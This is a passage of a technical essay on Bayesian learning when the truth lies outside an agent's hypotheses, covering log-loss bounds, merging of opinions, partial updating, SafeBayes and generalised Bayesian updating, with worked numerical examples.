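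This is far slower than the exponential learning of earlier examples. If d is 0.5, the prior is uniform, and the observed averages are exactly zero, the odds on self-blame are only about 9.5 to 1 after 10,000 observations and 95 to 1 after a million. The prior also matters much more. If the worker's prior density near zero ability were 1,000 times lower, she would need a million times as much data to reach the same odds. By comparison, overcoming prior odds of 1,000 to 1 took about 343 flips with coins of bias 0.6 and 0.5.

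The worker may well be mistaken. If her ability and circumstances equal d, she will see the same kind of data and still become convinced that she has no ability. The support of her prior contains the truth, but consistency fails because she cannot use the data to distinguish the truth from the self-blaming explanation.

The worker comes to blame herself here because self-blame needs only one coincidence, zero ability, while circumstance-blame needs two quantities to take exact values. But λ also depends on how precisely each coincidence has to hold, so Bayesian agents don't always come to favour the simpler explanation. Suppose the two means are q(c − d)ᵏ and q(q − c)ᵏ instead. With a larger k, small departures from d worsen the fit less, so more pairs near that point remain plausible. λ becomes 1/k for circumstance-blame and stays at 1/2 for self-blame. At k = 2 they are equal, and belief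 concentrates on the two explanations together. From k = 3 onwards the worker comes to blame her circumstances, even though this explanation still requires two coincidences.

The main theorem assumes that all the best-fitting parameters imply the same distribution, so it would not settle the tie between coins of bias 1/4 and 3/4. The log-odds between those coins swing by amounts that grow like √t. A polynomial advantage adds only a multiple of ln t to the log-odds, which the swings would soon exceed.

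## Can forecasts become accurate although the truth has zero prior probability?

An agent can settle on a false explanation and still forecast well. The worker who wrongly blames her own ability predicts her measures of success as accurately as someone who knows the truth, because both explanations imply the same data. Forecast accuracy therefore has to be measured separately from whether the explanation is true, usually by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. Someone who gives heads a probability of 0.6 has a log loss of 0.51 nats if the coin lands heads and 0.92 if it lands tails.

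### A limit on total loss

Before seeing any data, the agent gives a whole sequence of observations the probability

m(x₁…xₙ) = Σ P(h) × h(x₁…xₙ),

where the sum runs over its hypotheses h. No term is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any single term. Taking negative logarithms gives, for every hypothesis,

−ln m(x₁…xₙ) ≤ −ln h(x₁…xₙ) + ln[1/P(h)].

The probability m(x₁…xₙ) is also the product of the probabilities that the agent gave to each observation after updating on the earlier ones. The left side is therefore the agent's total log loss, and the first term on the right is the total log loss of h. So the agent's total loss exceeds that of h by at most ln[1/P(h)]. Ryabko (2020), in *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors*, remarks that this simple result can take some time to absorb, because the bound depends only on the prior. It holds for sequences of any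 length and data from any source.

If the truth has a prior of one in a million, the agent's total log loss is at most 13.8 nats higher than that of someone who knew the truth from the start, even over an infinite sequence. By Bayes' rule, the exact difference after n observations is ln[P(h|x₁…xₙ)/P(h)], where h is the true hypothesis, and it reaches 13.8 nats if the agent becomes certain of h.

This also limits how often the forecasts can be badly wrong. The expected total excess loss is the sum of the expected KL divergences of the agent's forecasts from the true probabilities. For coin flips, each divergence is at least twice the square of the forecast's error, so the expected number of flips on which the forecast is off by 0.1 or more is at most 13.8/0.02, or about 691. An agent comes close to this limit if it gives a bias of 0.6 one chance in a million and a bias of 0.5 the rest. If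 the true bias is 0.6, the agent typically takes about 686 flips to reach even odds between the two. For most of those flips it forecasts about 0.5, with an expected excess loss of 0.0201 nats on each.

When the support leaves out the truth, we can apply the same inequality to the closest hypothesis. If the observations are independent, the agent's expected excess loss is at most

n × D(p*||h) + ln[1/P(h)].

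For the agent who gives equal probability to 0.5 and 0.8 when the true bias is 0.6, this comes to 20.8 nats over 1,000 flips. About 0.7 nats are due to not knowing which hypothesis is better. The other 20.1 are due to giving the true bias zero probability, and this part grows with every flip.

### A prior that only surrounds the truth

The inequality is useless for a single hypothesis with prior zero, because ln(1/0) is infinite. But it extends to sets of hypotheses. Let N be a set with positive prior probability P(N), in which every hypothesis has a divergence of at most ε from the truth. If we drop every hypothesis outside N from the sum, m(x₁…xₙ) is at least P(N) times the average probability that the hypotheses in N give to the data. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, so the agent's expected excess loss is at most

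nε + ln[1/P(N)].

A smaller N lowers the first term and raises the second. For a uniform prior and a true bias of 0.6, the best N after 1,000 flips is the interval within about 0.015 of 0.6, which limits the excess loss to 4.0 nats. The actual expected excess loss is 2.7 nats. After a million flips, the limit is 7.4 nats and the actual expected loss is 6.2.

The total loss of the agent with the uniform prior grows without bound, roughly like ½ ln n after n flips, but its average loss per flip goes to zero. An agent that gives the exact truth zero probability can even do better, for a very long time, than one that gives it a positive probability. The agent that puts a probability of one in a million on the true bias, 0.6, and the rest on 0.5 soon loses 13.8 nats. The agent with the uniform prior would need about four trillion flips to lose that much.

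The same thing happens with more complicated data. Ryabko describes a mixture of forecasters, each of which has its own k and can learn any process that depends on only the last k observations. The mixture also learns to predict every stationary process (one whose statistics do not change over time), even though many of these depend on the entire past.

However, no prior puts positive probability near every possible truth. For any forecaster of coin flips, there is a sequence in which each outcome is the one the forecaster considered less likely. On that sequence, the forecaster's log loss is at least ln 2 nats per flip, which is no better than forecasting 0.5 every time.

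### Merging of opinions

Low log loss requires only good forecasts of the next observation. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that an agent's probabilities for the entire future can become accurate too. Let Q be the true distribution over infinite sequences and P the agent's predictive distribution over them. The theorem, as presented in QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions*, requires Q to be absolutely continuous with respect to P. This means that any event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q, including events that concern infinitely many observations. Then, on almost every sequence drawn from Q, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any future event, however distant, goes to zero when both are conditioned on the observations so far.

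The proof tracks the likelihood ratio Zₙ = Q(x₁…xₙ)/P(x₁…xₙ). Under the theorem's assumption, this ratio converges to a finite, positive number for almost every sequence drawn from Q. For any continuation of k observations, the ratio of its conditional probabilities under Q and P is Zₙ₊ₖ/Zₙ. Once Zₙ has nearly converged, that ratio is very likely to be close to one, so the two distributions assign nearly the same probabilities to future events.

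A grain of truth is enough for absolute continuity. If the agent gives the true distribution Q a positive prior probability w, then the agent's overall distribution P satisfies P(A) ≥ w × Q(A) for every event A, so P(A) can be zero only if Q(A) is.

But merging doesn't require a grain of truth. In QuantEcon's lecture, two agents have different priors over a coin's bias. The sceptic expects a bias of about 0.11, and the optimist expects about 0.89. Suppose a machine picks the bias at random from the sceptic's prior and then flips the coin forever. Let P be the optimist's distribution over the flips and Q the sceptic's. At a bias of p, the sceptic's prior density is ((1 − p)/p)⁷ times the optimist's. This ratio grows without limit as p approaches zero, so no positive w satisfies P(A) ≥ w × Q(A) for every event A. However, both densities are positive at every bias between 0 and 1, so absolute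 continuity holds and the optimist's opinions merge with the truth.

The theorem does not apply to a coin whose bias is simply 0.65. The proportion of heads tends to exactly 0.65 with true probability one, but both agents give this event probability zero, and no finite number of flips will change that. Each agent's distribution over the whole future therefore stays as far from the truth as possible. Absolute continuity is both necessary and sufficient for merging, and Ryabko points out that no single prior can merge with every possible bias. Such a prior would have to give positive probability to each of uncountably many limiting frequencies, which is impossible.

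The agents' forecasts of the next flip become accurate. In QuantEcon's simulation with a bias of 0.65, after 600 flips the sceptic gives heads a probability of about 0.635 and the optimist about 0.647. But their probabilities for some events in the distant future still differ by 0.23.

### Learning to predict other players

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, applied merging to infinitely repeated games. Each player starts with beliefs about the others' strategies, updates them by Bayes' rule and chooses the strategy with the highest expected payoff. If the distribution of actual play is absolutely continuous with respect to each player's beliefs, the players learn to predict the future of the game accurately. Because each player responds optimally to nearly correct predictions, their play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain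 by changing strategy alone.

A player who gives the opponent's true strategy a prior probability of one in a thousand satisfies the assumption. By the log-loss bound, that player's log loss over the whole game is at most 6.9 nats higher than if they had known the strategy from the start.

Giving the true strategy any probability at all is much harder to justify. An opponent's strategy depends on the opponent's own payoffs and beliefs, including beliefs about the first player, so a short list of simple strategies may well not include it. *Impossibility of predicting* (2012) presents very simple games of incomplete information in which players almost never learn to predict each other, even approximately, or come close to a Nash equilibrium. Later researchers have built classes of strategies that ensure the true strategy gets positive probability (a "grain of truth"), but rationality alone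 doesn't ensure this.

### Accurate about the near future

Most decisions depend on the near future. Miller and Sanchirico, in *Genericity of Nowhere Weak Merging*, credit Kalai and Lehrer with introducing weak merging in 1994. Weak merging requires only that the agent's forecasts for the next period become accurate, which implies accuracy over any fixed number of periods. The uniform prior on a coin's bias achieves weak merging whatever the bias is, but never full merging. According to Noguchi (2015), weak merging is enough for players to learn to play a Nash equilibrium.

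Lehrer and Smorodinsky, in *Compatible Measures and Merging*, weakened the requirement again. Their almost weak merging allows forecasts to stay wrong at some times, as long as the share of such times shrinks to zero. Suppose a coin always lands heads on flips 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and is fair on all other flips. An agent who is certain that the coin is always fair will make forecasts that are wrong by 0.5 infinitely often, but on only 20 of the first million flips.

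Lehrer and Smorodinsky show that almost weak merging can occur without absolute continuity, for instance when the agent's beliefs are "diffused around" the truth. The bound for neighbourhoods makes this plausible. If every neighbourhood of the truth has positive prior probability, the expected average loss eventually falls below any positive ε, so only a small share of forecasts can be badly wrong.

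*Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* objects to this whole line of research on the grounds that, among all possible priors over infinite sequences, the probability that two have any chance of merging even weakly is zero. Compatibility between beliefs is therefore a substantial assumption. But as with Freedman's topological result, it doesn't follow that actual agents will usually fail to agree. The sceptic and the optimist, for example, come to agree about the next flip because both treat the flips as independent given the bias.

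### When the truth is a mixture of the hypotheses

Evidence can also make a correct forecast wrong. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6, and an agent gives probability 2/3 to a bias of 0.5 and 1/3 to a bias of 0.8. Its first forecast for heads is 2/3 × 0.5 + 1/3 × 0.8 = 0.6. But 0.5 is the closer hypothesis, so by Berk's theorem the agent becomes certain of it and its forecasts fall to 0.5. This happens because the agent assumes that the bias is the same on every flip. If it had allowed the bias to vary at random from flip to flip, it could have kept its correct forecast.

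Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, study an agent who moves only part of the way to each Bayesian update:

new belief = (1 − γₙ) × old belief + γₙ × Bayesian posterior.

When γₙ equals one, this is Bayes' rule. Bervoets and colleagues prove that if γₙ shrinks at a suitable speed, the agent's forecasts almost surely converge to whichever mixture of its hypotheses has the smallest KL divergence from the truth. If the truth is a mixture of the hypotheses, the forecasts therefore converge to the truth. In the coin example, the agent's probabilities for the two hypotheses converge to 2/3 and 1/3 from any prior that gives both positive probability. The theorem assumes finitely many outcomes and hypotheses, and that every hypothesis gives every outcome positive probability.

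Their main example has three outcomes and three hypotheses, here named A, B and C:

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Truth | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

An equal mixture of A, B and C matches the truth exactly, while each hypothesis alone has a divergence of 0.049 nats.

A Bayesian agent starts by giving A, B and C equal probabilities. Each time outcome 1 occurs, the odds on A against C halve, and outcomes 2 and 3 count against B and C in the same way. The agent therefore favours whichever hypothesis gives the lowest probability to the rarest outcome. If the three outcomes have occurred 90, 100 and 110 times, the odds on A against B are 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1. The agent then forecasts outcome 1 with probability 0.2, although outcome 1 makes up 30 per cent of the data. Because the three hypotheses are tied,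 the agent keeps switching from near-certainty in one to near-certainty in another, as it did with the tied coins, and its forecasts never settle on 1/3.

### Why small steps lead somewhere else

Suppose the agent is nearly certain of A. The next observation multiplies the Bayesian odds on B against A by 2, 1/2 or 1, each with probability 1/3. The average of these factors is 1.17, but their product is 1, so the odds on B do not grow over a typical run.

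If the agent moves only a tenth of the way to each Bayesian update, the probability of B changes by a factor of about 1.1, 0.95 or 1. The product of these factors is 1.045, so B typically gains 4.5 per cent every three observations, and the agent moves away from its near-certainty. In general, which hypotheses gain probability depends on the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio under Bayes' rule, but on the average of the ratio itself when the steps are small.

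Some statisticians recommend another cautious rule, which raises every likelihood to a constant power below one before updating. With a power of 0.1, the three factors become 1.072, 0.933 and 1, and their product is still exactly one. The rule multiplies every change in the log-odds by that power, so the agent learns more slowly. But Bervoets and colleagues show that when one hypothesis is closest to the truth, the agent's beliefs still end up on the same single hypothesis as a Bayesian's.

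Their proof for partial updating splits each step into its average under the true distribution and random noise around that average. As the steps shrink, the noise averages out, and the belief follows a smooth path along which the divergence of the forecasts from the truth never increases. It can therefore settle only where the average movement is zero. The three-outcome example has seven such points:

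- certainty in A, B or C, with a divergence of 0.049 nats
- an even split between any two of them, with a divergence of 0.0095 nats
- an even split among all three, with a divergence of zero.

It remains to show that beliefs can't get stuck at any of the first six resting points. At each one, there is at least one hypothesis with zero probability whose probability would grow if it were above zero. At the even split between A and B, for example, the average factor for C is 1.056. The agent starts with some probability on every hypothesis and never reduces any of them to zero, so its beliefs move away from these points. The general proof is harder because the unwanted resting points can form continuous lines, which standard theorems about such processes do not cover.

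The step sizes must meet two conditions. The sum of γₙ over all n must be infinite, or the agent's beliefs may stop short of the best mixture, as they can with steps of 1/n². The sum of exp(−c/γₙ) must also be finite for every positive c, so that the noise dies away. Steps of 1/n or 1/√n meet both conditions, but 1/ln n shrinks slightly too slowly for the second. With a constant γ the beliefs need not settle, but if γ is small enough they are near the best mixture most of the time.

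### What partial updating costs

Partial updating is slow when one of the hypotheses is true. The likelihood ratio of a false hypothesis to the true one averages exactly one, so once the agent is close to the truth, small steps hardly move its beliefs on average. Suppose a coin has bias 0.6 and an agent starts with equal probabilities on 0.6 and 0.5. By a rough calculation, an agent using steps of 1/√n still has about a quarter of its belief on 0.5 after 1,000 flips and about 1 per cent after a million. A Bayesian would typically have 2 in a billion on 0.5 after 1,000 flips.

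Good forecasts may also be the wrong goal. Bervoets and colleagues consider an agent who wants to know which of two states the world is in. In the actual state a signal is high with probability 2/3, but the agent thinks this probability is 1/10 in that state and 9/10 in the other. A Bayesian becomes certain of the wrong state, while the partial updater settles on a probability of 7/24 for the right one. If we swap the two probabilities the agent assumes, the Bayesian becomes certain of the right state and the partial updater gives it only 17/24. In both cases the partial updater forecasts the signal perfectly. I would recommend partial updating to someone who has to predict the signal, but not to someone who needs to identify the state and has reason to think that the signals will on the whole favor the true one.

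### When no Bayesian mixture forecasts well

Ryabko proves that for some sets of hypotheses, every Bayesian mixture forecasts much worse than the best hypothesis in the set, although a forecaster outside the set can match it. His proof uses sequences of zeros and ones in which the proportion of ones settles at a fixed value, say 0.4. Each such sequence has its own hypothesis, which assigns probability 0.4 to a one at each step while the data match the sequence. After the first mismatch, the hypothesis always forecasts a third symbol, 2.

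Whichever of these sequences occurs, the hypothesis attached to it loses 0.673 nats per observation in the long run. A forecaster who always assigns probability 0.4 to a one does equally well without knowing the sequence. A Bayesian who uses only the hypotheses in the set has to divide its prior among the sequences, and the share that still matches the data shrinks exponentially. Averaged over the sequences, this adds at least another 0.673 nats per observation to its loss. The total is then at least about 1.35 nats, which is worse than the 1.10 nats the agent would lose by giving all three symbols equal probability.

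This doesn't contradict the log-loss bound. The set is uncountable, so almost all of its hypotheses have prior zero, and no group of hypotheses with a fixed positive share of the prior stays close to the true sequence. For any countable set, the agent can give every hypothesis a positive prior, and the bound limits the agent's total excess loss relative to each one.

The difficulty also disappears when the set contains the truth. Ryabko (2018), in *Finite-time optimality of Bayesian predictors*, proves that for any set and any forecaster, some Bayesian mixture over the set has a total expected loss that exceeds the forecaster's by at most an amount of order ln n, whichever member of the set is true. Ryabko concludes that it is better to enlarge the set until it includes the truth, even if its members become too varied for any forecaster's average loss to go to zero. This advice is reasonable,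 but the counterexample depends on hypotheses that, unlike most statistical models, become useless after a single surprise.

### How much a wider range of truths costs

Leaving out the truth makes learning harder by a much smaller amount when the hypotheses are more ordinary. In *Misspecified Universal Learning*, Vituri and Feder (2026) compare an agent with the best hypothesis in a set Θ when the truth may be anything in a wider set Φ. They define the agent's regret as its extra expected log loss and look for the forecaster with the smallest worst-case regret.

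The best forecaster is a Bayesian mixture over the whole of Φ, with a prior concentrated on Θ and the distributions near it. When the truth is far from Θ, even the best hypothesis in Θ forecasts badly, so the agent can match that hypothesis without preparing for that truth in particular. The optimal prior accounts for this by maximising the information that the data carry about which distribution is true, minus the average divergence of that distribution from Θ.

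As a result, the worst-case regret depends mainly on Θ. Vituri and Feder calculate this regret for an agent who forecasts the thousandth flip of a coin and competes with biases between 0.25 and 0.75. If the true bias is in that range, the worst-case regret is 0.9798/2000, or about 0.0005 nats. If the true bias can be anything from 0 to 1, the worst-case regret rises by only 0.2 per cent, to 0.9816/2000.

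Their general theorem applies only if the extra loss from having to learn which member of Φ is true becomes negligible per observation. Ryabko's sequences violate this condition because each new digit is nearly as hard to predict as the last. Even when the condition holds, the theorem's upper and lower bounds on total regret may be far apart. In one example with infinitely many parameters, the lower bound grows like ln n and the upper bound like (ln n)².

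Vituri and Feder also consider an agent who can mix only the hypotheses in Θ, as a Bayesian with a dogmatic prior must. For coins and Markov chains, this restriction adds at most a fixed penalty to the total regret. But forecasts can have low regret and still be inaccurate. If the true bias is 0.9, the best hypothesis between 0.25 and 0.75 is 0.75, and it loses 0.0725 nats per flip relative to the truth. That loss is about 150 times the worst-case regret on the thousandth flip, and more data will not reduce it.

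## Is the hypothesis closest in KL divergence a good guide?

The hypothesis closest to the truth in KL divergence has the lowest expected log loss of all the agent's hypotheses, and under suitable conditions a Bayesian agent eventually settles on it. But an agent often wants the answer to one particular question, and the closest hypothesis may be wrong about that question.

Suppose an observation has three possible outcomes, and the agent wants to know whether the first is likelier than the second. It considers two hypotheses:

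| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Divergence from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0 |
| A | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| B | 0.549 | 0.45 | 0.001 | 0.149 |

B gives the right answer and A the wrong one, yet B's divergence is 28 times as large. Nearly all of the difference comes from outcome 3, which occurs once in 20 observations, although B gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000. Each occurrence multiplies the odds on A by 50. Outcome 1, the only one that favours B, multiplies the odds on B by only 1.22. After 100 typical observations, an agent that started with even odds favours A by about 1.7 million to 1, so the agent is practically certain, wrongly, that outcome 2 is more likely than outcome 1.

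This agent would do better to ignore outcome 3, because it shows that B is wrong about rare outcomes, which has no bearing on the question. If the agent compared only how well the hypotheses predict which of the other two outcomes occurs, the divergences would be 0.0055 for A and 0.0011 for B. It would typically reach 99 to 1 in favour of B after about 1,090 observations.

Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, traces this sensitivity to the logarithm. Log loss grows without limit as the probability a model gave to what happened approaches zero, so slightly changing how the model treats extreme values, or removing one outlier, can greatly change the conclusions. Some statisticians therefore replace KL divergence with a measure that limits the influence of rare outcomes. One such measure adds up the squared differences between a hypothesis's probabilities and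 the true ones, which gives 0.0050 for A and 0.0048 for B. B is now slightly closer, but an agent using the corresponding updating rule would typically need about 46,000 observations to reach odds of 99 to 1. This measure is more robust than KL divergence but no better tailored to the agent's question.

### Intervals of the wrong width

Even when the closest hypothesis gives the right answer, the agent may be far too sure of it, or not sure enough. Bayesians often report a 95 per cent credible interval, a range that holds 95 per cent of their posterior probability. In smooth models that contain the truth, about 95 per cent of such intervals contain the true value when samples are large. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved that when the model is wrong, the posterior still approaches a normal distribution centred on a good estimate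 of the KL minimiser, but its width is generally wrong, so 95 per cent coverage is no longer guaranteed.

Their example is an agent that wants to learn the mean of a normal distribution and is certain that the variance is 1, when it is really σ². After n observations, the agent's 95 per cent interval extends 1.96/√n either side of the sample average. But the average has a standard deviation of σ/√n, so the interval should extend 1.96σ/√n. If σ is 2, the agent's interval contains the true mean only 67 per cent of the time, and if σ is 10, only 16 per cent. If σ is one half, the interval almost always contains the mean but is twice as wide as it needs to be. More data doesn't correct this, because both widths shrink at the same rate.

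The agent calculates the width of its posterior from how sharply its log-likelihood peaks, which here depends on the variance it assumes. The real spread of its estimates also depends on how much the data actually vary. The two match if the model is right, but Bayes' rule doesn't guarantee that they match otherwise.

### A regression that misses a good hypothesis

In both examples so far, the agent at least settles on the closest hypothesis. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) found an ordinary-looking regression problem in which a Bayesian goes a long time without settling on the closest hypothesis, even though it is an excellent one.

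The agent predicts a number Y from up to 50 variables. In the simulation, Y is 0.1 times the sum of the first four variables plus normal noise with variance 1/40, and the other 46 variables are irrelevant. The agent doesn't know how many variables matter, and its prior favours small numbers. When the data are generated this way, standard Bayesian regression does very well.

Grünwald and van Ommen then made one of the agent's assumptions false, namely that the noise variance is the same for every observation. Before each observation they tossed a fair coin. If it landed heads, they set Y and all the variables to zero. If it landed tails, they generated the observation as before but with twice the noise variance, so the average noise variance was still 1/40. The agent's closest hypothesis still has the right four variables, with the right coefficients and average noise. The extra points at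 zero lie exactly on the true regression line, so they look harmless.

Standard Bayes did badly on these data. Until about 100 observations, its squared prediction error was about three times that of the closest hypothesis. It gave most of its probability to models with far too many variables, and it overstated the accuracy of its predictions. It eventually recovered, but this took much longer with 100 available variables than with 50. Grünwald and van Ommen suspect that with infinitely many variables it would never recover. They did not prove this, but Grünwald and John Langford had already proved a similar result for a more artificial classification problem.

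These results do not contradict the theorems on KL minimisers, because this problem violates one of the weakest known conditions for those theorems.

They also seem to conflict with the bound on log loss from the previous section. By that bound, the agent's forecasts can't be much worse on average than those of the closest hypothesis, and in fact they were better. In one run, the agent's total log loss was more than 30 nats below that of the closest hypothesis by about the 90th observation. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression, because a forecaster with low log loss can also compress data well. If the agent's model and prior were right, a lead of 30 nats over the true hypothesis would have probability at most e⁻³⁰, or about one in ten trillion.

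The agent achieves this by mixing bad hypotheses. A regression with many variables can fit the noisy points closely, which makes the remaining noise look small. At zero, where the easy points lie, all these regressions predict nearly the same value with little noise, so their mixture has very low variance there. Halving the variance of a normal forecast lowers its log loss by 0.35 nats when the outcome falls exactly at the centre, as half of all the points do here. The regressions predict badly elsewhere, but the log loss this adds is smaller than the reduction at zero.

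For single hypotheses in this model with a given noise variance, lower expected log loss means lower squared error. This no longer holds for the mixture, because its noise variance differs across inputs, while that of any single hypothesis is constant. An agent that wanted only low log loss would do well, but one that wanted to predict Y closely or know which variables matter would do badly.

Grünwald and van Ommen admit they chose the example "evilly", and the effect is smaller if the easy points vary a little instead of all being zero. But the problem seems to arise in practice too. They cite work by Rianne de Heide that found it in daily maximum temperatures at Seattle airport and in air pollution data from London.

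### Learning more slowly

Their remedy is the cautious rule from the previous section, which raises every likelihood to a power w below one, called the learning rate:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihoodʷ.

This is Bayes' rule when w is one, and the agent never learns anything when w is zero. When a Bayesian's beliefs settle, the rule ends up on the same hypothesis as Bayes' rule, but the regression shows that a smaller w can bring the agent there much sooner, which can make the rule worth using.

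To see why, let q̃ be the closest hypothesis, and replace each hypothesis q with an imaginary one that gives outcome x the probability

p*(x) × [q(x)/q̃(x)]ʷ.

When q is q̃, this is the true distribution. For any two of the imaginary hypotheses, the ordinary Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between them by the ratio of the original likelihoods raised to the power w, because p* and q̃ cancel. So an agent with a learning rate of w behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian whose hypotheses include the truth, and the usual theorems about learning the truth apply to it.

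This works only if the probabilities of each imaginary hypothesis add up to no more than one. (If they add up to less, we can assign the rest to an outcome that never occurs.) Suppose a coin has bias 0.6 and the hypotheses are 0.5, which is closer, and 0.8. The probabilities of the imaginary version of 0.8 add up to 0.6 × 1.6ʷ + 0.4 × 0.4ʷ. This is 1.12 when w is one, which is too much, but it is below one for any positive w up to about 0.38. With a smaller w, though, the agent needs more data, about 1/w times as much for a given change in its odds.

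The right w depends on the unknown truth, so the agent has to estimate it. Choosing the w with the lowest log loss fails in the regression, because hypercompression lowers log loss and so favours a w near one. Grünwald and van Ommen's algorithm, SafeBayes, instead goes through the data in order for each w and calculates the log loss the agent should expect if it drew one hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and forecast with that alone. It then picks the w with the lowest total. An agent split evenly between biases of 0.4 and 0.6 forecasts a fair coin perfectly, with a log loss of 0.693 nats per flip. A hypothesis drawn at random from its beliefs has an expected log loss of 0.714. SafeBayes uses the second figure, so a mixture of bad hypotheses does not get a lower loss when their errors cancel out.

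In the regression, SafeBayes was slightly worse than standard Bayes when the model was right and far better when it was wrong. With the easy points included, SafeBayes needed about twice as many observations to reach a given accuracy, as we would expect when half the observations carry little information. In a simpler version with polynomial curves, it chose a learning rate of about 0.4 after 100 observations.

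Grünwald and van Ommen point out two weaknesses of SafeBayes in their supplementary material. The learning rate it chooses depends on the order of the data, even when the order is meaningless, and their proofs that it works require fairly restrictive conditions.

A lower learning rate also does not help the agent that wanted to rank two outcomes. With w = 0.4, the agent would still favour the wrong hypothesis by about 310 to 1 after 100 typical observations.

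### Updating on the loss that matters

To get the ranking right, the agent can change what it counts as a good fit. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, argue that an agent can rationally update its beliefs with any loss function that connects the data to what it wants to know. The rule, with a learning rate included, is

posterior ∝ prior × exp(−w × total loss).

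If the loss is log loss and w is one, this is Bayes' rule. Jewson explains that the posterior chosen in this way minimises the sum of its expected loss on the data and its KL divergence from the prior. Using KL divergence to measure the distance from the prior makes the result the same whether the agent updates on all the data together or in batches.

In the ranking example, suppose a hypothesis loses one point whenever the first or second outcome occurs and it had ranked that outcome below the other. A loses 0.50 points per observation on average and B loses 0.45, so the agent eventually becomes certain of B. An agent that wants to know a median can likewise learn it by using the absolute size of its error as the loss. A normal model fitted by log loss learns the mean instead, as Grünwald and van Ommen note, and the mean can be far from the median. If waiting times follow an exponential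 distribution with a mean of ten minutes, the median is 6.9 minutes.

But the scale of the loss is now arbitrary. With w at one, the odds on B against A are eⁿ, where n is the number of times outcome 1 has occurred minus the number of times outcome 2 has. When n is 1, the odds are 2.7 to 1. If each mistake counted ten points instead of one, they would be 22,000 to 1. Probabilities must add up to one, which fixes the scale of log loss, but points have no such constraint. For this reason *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) requires the loss to be calibrated against the prior, so that the posterior keeps its meaning as a probability.

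Even w = 1 is much too high here. The agent typically reaches odds of 99 to 1 after 92 observations, when outcome 2 is still ahead in about three runs out of ten. A suitable rate would be about 0.105, but we had to know the true probabilities to calculate it. With that rate, the agent has the same odds as a Bayesian who knows that the truth is either (0.50, 0.45, 0.05) or the same distribution with the first two probabilities swapped, and it takes about 870 observations to reach 99 to 1.

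### How to choose the learning rate

Jewson describes several ways of choosing w from the data, most of which try to match the agent's stated uncertainty to the real spread of its estimates over repeated samples. In the example with the unknown variance, this means setting w to 1/σ². But one learning rate can't generally correct every interval. If the agent estimates two means and assumes that both variances are 1, when they are really 4 and 1/4, the first interval needs a w of 1/4 and the second a w of 4. Choosing 1/4 makes the second interval four times too wide. Other methods adjust the shape of the posterior separately for each parameter, which avoids this problem in large samples.

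Lee, Liu and Nicholls (2025), in *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference*, recommend setting aside some of the data and using it to form a posterior for the learning rate w. The agent can't just put a prior on w and learn it from the same data as everything else. The paper gives two versions of this method, one for estimating the KL minimiser and one for prediction, because the best w may differ between the two.

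There is some dispute about whether prediction can be used to choose the learning rate, w. Lee and colleagues report a 2025 result by McLatchie and others that, in large samples, forecasts hardly depend on w. Suppose an agent with a uniform prior has seen 600 heads in 1,000 flips. It gives the next head a probability of 0.5998 if w is 1 and 0.598 if w is 0.1, but its 95 per cent interval for the chance of heads runs from 0.57 to 0.63 in the first case and from 0.50 to 0.69 in the second. Nobody could choose between these rates by checking the forecasts. Lee and colleagues reply that their method is for a training sample of fixed size, where the rate can still matter, and a growing set of held-out data. This seems right for small samples, but agents with a lot of training data still cannot calibrate their intervals by prediction alone.

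A more radical proposal changes the penalty for departing from the prior. Under Bayes' rule, giving any probability to a hypothesis with zero prior probability incurs an infinite KL penalty, so the agent never does it. *Rates of Convergence of Generalised Variational Inference Posteriors under Prior Misspecification* (Mildner, Giampouras and Damoulas, 2025) replaces KL divergence with a measure with an upper limit. Under the paper's conditions, the agent's beliefs then concentrate on the hypotheses with the lowest loss, whatever the prior was.

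For example, suppose an agent considers coin biases of 0.5 and 0.6 and puts all its prior on 0.5. If the penalty is the total variation distance between the old and new beliefs, moving all belief to 0.6 incurs the maximum penalty of one. After 50 flips with 30 heads, 0.6 fits better than 0.5 by 1.007 nats, which exceeds the penalty, so the agent moves all its belief there at once.

This agent overcomes a zero prior after 50 flips, but its conclusion can depend on how the flips are batched, which wouldn't happen with KL divergence. If it updates after each batch of 25 flips, and each batch has 15 heads, the gain is only 0.503 each time, so it stays at 0.5. Two agents with the same prior and the same 50 flips can therefore end up certain of different hypotheses. The method also can't reach the truth unless it is already on the agent's list of hypotheses, as 0.6 is here.

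### What is the probability of a hypothesis known to be false?

The probability of a hypothesis normally means the probability that it is true. An agent that knows all its hypotheses are false should then give each of them probability zero, and Bayes' rule could not update those probabilities. Yet statisticians routinely assign positive probabilities to hypotheses they know are false, and it is not obvious what these probabilities mean.

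The agent's probabilities might be conditional on one of the hypotheses being true. This interpretation is coherent, but it gives the agent no reason to act on those probabilities, because the agent knows that none of the hypotheses is true.

It is more useful to interpret the probability of a hypothesis as the probability that it is the closest one available, since a false hypothesis can be the closest. This interpretation also fits what Bayesian agents eventually learn. Jewson credits Stephen Walker, among others, with establishing that a misspecified Bayesian learns about the KL minimiser. But Bayes' rule does not give the right probabilities for this claim, because it uses the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true, when it should use their probability if the hypothesis is merely the closest.

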